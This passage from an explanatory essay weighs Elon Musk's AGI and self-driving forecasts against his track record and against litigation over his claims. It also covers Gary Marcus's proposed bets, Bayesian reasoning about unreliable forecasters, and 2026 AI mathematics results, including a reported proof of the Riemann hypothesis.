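By the deadline, AI had overtaken every individual in breadth, but a clever teenager still beat it at a written mathematics test. Musk never specified which comparison he meant, so a defender could cite the first fact and a critic the second. Quartz reports that Marcus raised a related objection in 2024, that computers had been "smarter" than humans in some respects for decades. The critic has the better case if "any one human" includes the best person at each task. On the looser reading, nobody can show that the forecast failed, but it was also a much weaker claim than the headlines suggested.

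A test agreed in advance would have avoided most of this. In 2022 Wadhwa and Marcus published one, attached to a bet, that Marcus had compiled with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. AI would count as AGI if it could do at least three of five things:

- watch a film and accurately explain the characters, conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
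- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

People could still argue about what "reliably" or "competent" means, but they would be arguing over results. AI could pass without learning to cook, so the test fits Musk's later focus on digital work. But the test is much easier to meet than his August 2026 claim, because a system could do four of the five tasks and still be worse than the best human novelist, lawyer or programmer.

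### The forecast of AGI in 2026

xAI's possible 2026 date for reaching AGI passes at the end of December. AI in general has made extraordinary progress this year. On 20 November, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of verification code, according to The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Within the same ten days, AI systems also helped separate major classes of algebraic complexity and solved a series of combinatorics problems, some of them for a 16-year-old working on her laptop, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

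*‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who concluded that AI no longer lacks intelligence, only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". If Wang is right, the most capable models may already meet a definition of AGI based on reasoning ability, but not clearly one based on doing people's jobs, because know-how and experimentation are a large part of many jobs. VentureBeat adds that human researchers still choose the problems, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Riemann proof, wrote that he had guided Claude through it, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026).

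None of this came from xAI. In mid-September Musk rated Grok 4.7 about level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 and hoped that Grok 4.9 would match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When someone asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he replied that AGI would be Grok 5, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Grok 4.8 was then just finishing its training. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск назвав терміни виходу ШІ рівня GPT-6 і Claude Fable* (2026) reports that later that month he was "cautiously optimistic" about catching up with GPT-6 or Claude Fable within two or three months, and thought his company, now called SpaceXAI, could take the lead in about six if its progress kept accelerating. On that schedule, Grok would take the lead around March 2027, after the 2026 deadline. AGI from xAI this year is therefore unlikely unless the definition is loose enough to include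 models that Musk himself did not count as AGI.

Musk has nevertheless announced that superintelligence, which goes beyond AGI, is already here. On 22 November, after the Riemann proof, he posted "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," adding "Welcome to the Singularity" (reproduced in GeenStijl's *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé*, 2026). Superintelligence usually means AI whose intellect exceeds that of humans, but Musk's standard seems to be lower. EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test* reports him as saying that a proof would meet his definition because it would be beyond current human ability.

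This is at least a test that AI can pass or fail, and the machine-verified proof that VentureBeat describes meets it, but it tests only one achievement. Chess programs have been able to beat every human player for about two decades, and nobody calls them superintelligent, because they can do nothing else. Claude's abilities are far more general, but the proof alone does not show that it beats people at accounting, legal work or customer support. Musk's August forecast requires AI to beat people at all of these, and a single digital task at which the best people still outperform AI at the end of 2027 would prove it wrong.

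## Does the self-driving record discredit the AGI forecasts?

Commentators often respond to Musk's AGI forecasts by citing his missed Full Self-Driving deadlines. This argument is attractive because it requires no knowledge of AI, but it tends to conflate three claims: that Musk is a poor judge of timing, that he has a stake in predicting early dates, and that AGI is therefore far off. There is good evidence for the first two, but the third does not follow from them.

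### The commentators' argument

Morris made the argument briefly in April 2024. He called Musk's forecasts "often premature", especially for products Musk was trying to sell, and cited self-driving, the Cybertruck and a flight to Mars that Musk had once promised for 2024. He added that Musk was then seeking billions of dollars from investors for xAI.

Gizmodo was blunter in December 2025, writing that Musk's predictions often have "ulterior motives". It pointed out that he signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and that news of his own AI project emerged less than a month later. This hints at an ulterior motive, although someone who feared other companies' AI might also want to build a rival.

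In March 2026 Electrek called the AGI claims the "same playbook" as the self-driving promises. Tesla's deliveries had fallen 9 percent in 2025, and Electrek argued that the company's market value of about $1.5 trillion depended entirely on investors seeing it as an AI and robotics company. Electrek also wrote that Musk had been wrong about AI "every single time", but this overstates the record, because his forecasts for 2029 could not yet be tested.

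Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, made the fullest case on 2 September 2026, two days after Musk's "anything digital" post. He argues that Musk moves his dates back without saying so, that Musk's errors "invariably" help his share price, and that reporters rarely check Musk's record before repeating his predictions.

Marcus is right about the dates, as Musk's August post did not mention that his 2025 deadline had passed. "Invariably" is nearly right for self-driving, but Tesla started Cybercab production about eight months before Musk's deadline. Marcus's complaint about reporters is less fair. His main example is an article in The Information, a technology news site, that repeated Musk's forecasts about robots and the economy without evaluating them. But the site had reported in December 2025 on Musk's missed deadlines for robots, robotaxis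 and AI models.

Musk thinks people should trust his forecasts more than they do. "People don’t realise that what I’m saying will come to pass," he told The Economist (*Elon Musk’s vision of the future*, 2026). *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that on 3 December he told Tesla's shareholders he was 99 percent confident its driverless systems would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Six weeks earlier, Tesla's AI chief had said that customers' cars would drive unsupervised only where Robotaxi operates. Predictions made with well-founded 99 percent confidence should fail about once in a hundred times, but Musk has missed nearly every deadline he has set for self-driving.

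### The bets Musk did not take

Marcus has offered Musk a bet three times. In 2022, after Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Marcus proposed a $100,000 bet in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. It was based on a five-task test he had compiled with Ernest Davis, and he later clarified that a single system had to pass three of the tasks. Other experts increased the stake to $500,000, and Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on its website. Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that Musk should either accept or admit that his forecasts were "little more than off-the-cuff hunches".

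In April 2024, Marcus made a second offer, to bet $1 million that AI smarter than the smartest individual humans would not arrive by the end of 2025. The investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's representatives about the offer and got no reply. Marcus offered another $1 million against the August 2026 forecast. Musk has not responded to any of the three offers.

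Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doubts his own forecasts, because a million dollars is trivial to him and losing to a well-known critic would be embarrassing. Marcus wrote in 2024 that he would not have taken the second bet in Musk's place either, because Musk would lose if the best humans could still do even one intellectual task that AI could not.

The 2022 bet was much more favorable to Musk. In January 2025, the page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts, showed a 96 percent chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030. Musk ignored the 2022 bet, but he would probably have won it if one system can do those tasks.

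### Musk's interest in early dates

The investors who sued Tesla in 2023 (Lamontagne v. Tesla) cited Musk's financial interest as evidence of fraud. They said he received about $39.4 billion, nearly $34 billion of it profit, from selling Tesla shares between February 2019 and February 2023. The judge found that this did not show he was cashing out at other shareholders' expense, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

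After the judge dismissed the case in September 2024, much of the attention was on the phrase "corporate puffery". Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense* quotes the order, which treated statements such as "aspirationally by the end of the year" as too vague for an investor to rely on. Electrek joked that the judge agreed reasonable investors would not believe Musk.

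The ruling was narrower than that. *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Goodwin titled after another case, explains it. US law protects a company's statements about the future if they come with meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot show that the speaker knew they were false. The judge applied this protection to the projected timeline and called many of the other statements puffery. She declined to call the more specific safety claims puffery, but found that the investors had not shown them to be false.

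The investors appealed and lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). The three judges found that at least four of the eight disputed statements about timing were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk disbelieved them. They also found that his financial motive was not enough to show intent, partly because he may have sold the shares to pay for Twitter. The court declined to rehear the case, as Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reports. Another investor filed a similar suit in Texas in August 2025, and in April 2026 Tesla asked the court to dismiss it, according to Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*.

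The courts decided whether the investors had enough evidence of fraud to continue, not whether Musk's forecasts were reliable. A forecaster who sincerely believes dates that are always too early would win this case and still be unreliable. The ruling also leaves open whether Musk's interests influenced his beliefs.

Musk has a clear financial interest in optimistic self-driving forecasts. Tesla is worth about $1.68 trillion, roughly 196 times the earnings analysts expect for 2027, and Ehsan writes that autonomy supports much of that value. Musk's AGI forecasts bear more directly on xAI, which needs investors. His forecast was 2029 before he founded xAI and the end of 2025 when it was raising money. That is what one would expect if his interests affected his dates, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two forecasts and gave people with no financial stake a reason to expect AGI sooner.

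### What an unreliable forecast is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance of AGI next year, and then hears a forecaster predict it. How much the listener should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the forecaster is to say "next year" when AGI is a year away than when it is not.

Suppose AGI arrives the next year in 20 of 100 situations like this one. A good forecaster might say "next year" in 18 of those 20 situations and in only 8 of the other 80, which makes the prediction nine times as likely when it is true (90 percent against 10 percent). The prediction then comes true in 18 of the 26 situations in which the listener hears it, or 69 percent. A forecaster who always says "next year" is right in 20 of the 100 situations, so hearing the prediction should leave the listener's estimate at the original 20 percent.

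The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4. The table shows how hearing the prediction changes it.

| How much likelier the forecaster is to say "next year" when it is true | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|
| 9 times | 69% |
| 3 times | 43% |
| 1.5 times | 27% |
| Equally likely | 20% |
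| Half as likely | 11% |

Musk's forecast could lower the listener's estimate of the probability that AGI is near only if he were less likely to predict AGI when it was near than when it was not, as in the last row. None of these commentators argues that, so his record is a reason to ignore his forecast rather than to treat it as evidence against near-term AGI.

Musk's self-driving success rate is a reasonable starting point for judging his AGI forecast only for someone who knows nothing else about AI. One of his eleven settled autonomy predictions on the Hudson Labs list came true on time, so a critic might give the AGI forecast about a 9 percent chance. But that rate depends on the difficulty of what he was predicting as well as on his judgment. Someone who predicts rain every day will nearly always be wrong in a desert and often be right in Scotland, so their record in the desert is no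 guide to the weather in Scotland.

"Ignore" is also slightly too strong. Musk does not always say "next year" about AGI. In 2022 he said 2029. His shift to earlier dates may therefore contain some information, but much of the shift was probably a reaction to progress everyone could see.

The same reasoning limits how much credit Musk should get if he is eventually right. Someone who predicts every year that AGI will arrive the next year will be right once if it ever arrives. If Musk repeats his forecast until then, his one correct prediction will not show that he knew when AGI would arrive.

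### How far driving resembles AGI

There are good reasons to expect Musk to make the same mistake about AGI as about cars. He uses the same phrase, "next year", about AI systems that his own companies sell or are trying to build. He also seems to reason the same way, by assuming that a fast trend will continue until the problem is solved. The Ninth Circuit notes that Tesla told California's regulators Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" when he gave his self-driving dates. In April 2024, he justified his AGI forecast by how quickly AI hardware was growing.

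The trend in driving was misleading because the last part of the problem was the hardest. Marcus warned in 2022 that the same would happen with AGI. AI has plenty of data about common situations and handles them well, which makes a problem look nearly solved, but it has little data about rare ones. Marcus also guaranteed that Tesla would not ship Level 5 cars that year or the next, and he was right.

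A car has to handle almost every rare situation correctly the first time, because one mistake can kill someone. Mistakes matter less in much intellectual work. An AI trying to prove a theorem can fail a thousand times and lose only computing time, as long as it succeeds once and someone can check the proof. Driverless cars also need regulators' approval, which proving a theorem doesn't, and insurers and courts have to settle who pays after a crash.

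This difference helps Musk less with his August 2026 forecast, which covers all digital work. A lawyer cannot file many versions of a brief and keep only the one without invented cases. In a post on X, Marcus rightly objected to the assumption that success on "highly verifiable problems in math" would carry over to everything else. The slow progress of self-driving is a more relevant warning for legal work or accounting, where errors have serious consequences and are harder to detect, than for mathematics.

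Musk's self-driving promises also depended on his own company, Tesla, whereas his forecast for digital work could come true through Anthropic, OpenAI or Google even if xAI fails. His habit of overestimating his own engineers therefore matters less for that forecast. It matters most for his claim that Tesla will build AGI in a humanoid robot. Tesla would have to make the robot physically safe and solve an AI problem that Marcus considers far harder than driving, because homes vary more in design than roads do.

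### What other forecasters expect

Other people publish AGI forecasts and explain them, so nobody has to rely on Musk for a date. Some of the latest forecasts are close to his. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reports that all its forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one of the leading labs. Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

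These dates suggest that Musk is not alone in taking 2027 seriously. But he says AI "will" be superhuman at anything digital by the end of that year, while the AI Futures Project gives a similar outcome about a 50 percent chance. The group has also measured and published its own error. In February 2026 it estimated that progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace it had predicted, so it too had been early.

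AI forecasts often set dates that are too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker from AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent predictions by August 2026, and only one had come true. Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was among the four misses, alongside predictions by Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but they are a reason to be careful with anyone's forecast for 2027, not only Musk's.

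Anadolu Agency's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports that Marcus was still sceptical in December 2026, when he told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, because current systems are unreliable and lack deep understanding. Unlike the argument from Musk's record, his argument gives a reason to think AGI is far off, and it can be tested against how AI systems perform.

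### Marcus's ten challenges

Marcus set such a test himself on 30 December 2024, when he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. Brundage bet that it could, at odds of ten to one against himself, which imply about 91 percent confidence.

Four of the tasks come from the 2022 test: the film, the novel, the bug-free code and the conversion of proofs. Three of the new ones are to write a short biography or obituary without inventing facts, learn almost any new video game within hours, and write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases. The other three, which would stretch the most capable humans, are to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber discoveries.

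On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". By then AI had already made major discoveries. An OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and AI solved the Jacobian conjecture in July, as Fortune (2026) reported. Marcus's count was defensible only if AI had to satisfy the full wording of the bet, which requires "paradigm-shifting" discoveries with little or no human involvement.

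The count looks worse now. Within a week of his post, AI produced a result on the equations of fluid motion. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", although he also raised questions about the proof's origins. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Schneier (2026) had still judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" in August, in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, but that is hard to maintain after the Riemann proof.

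The Riemann proof is important enough for the discovery task, but the judges could reasonably reject it because a mathematician guided Claude through it. They might also ask whether it shifts a paradigm. The Algorithmic Bridge quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying in August that his company's model was not "building new branches of mathematics".

AI is probably closest to passing the proof-conversion task. The verification code for the Riemann proof shows that AI can put an enormous argument into checkable form. One proof is not enough, because the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, but "approximately zero" no longer describes the situation well. For the film, novel and video game tasks, Marcus cited no test that AI had failed. Brundage needs eight passes. Even if AI passes seven tasks, he still needs one of the three that are hardest to judge,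 which are the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. If AI fails any of the other seven, he needs at least two of those three.

The arithmetic applied to Musk's forecasts also applies to Marcus's. Someone who predicts every year that AGI will not arrive the next year will be right until it does, however little they know about AI. Marcus's better record on dates is therefore not strong evidence that he is right about 2027.
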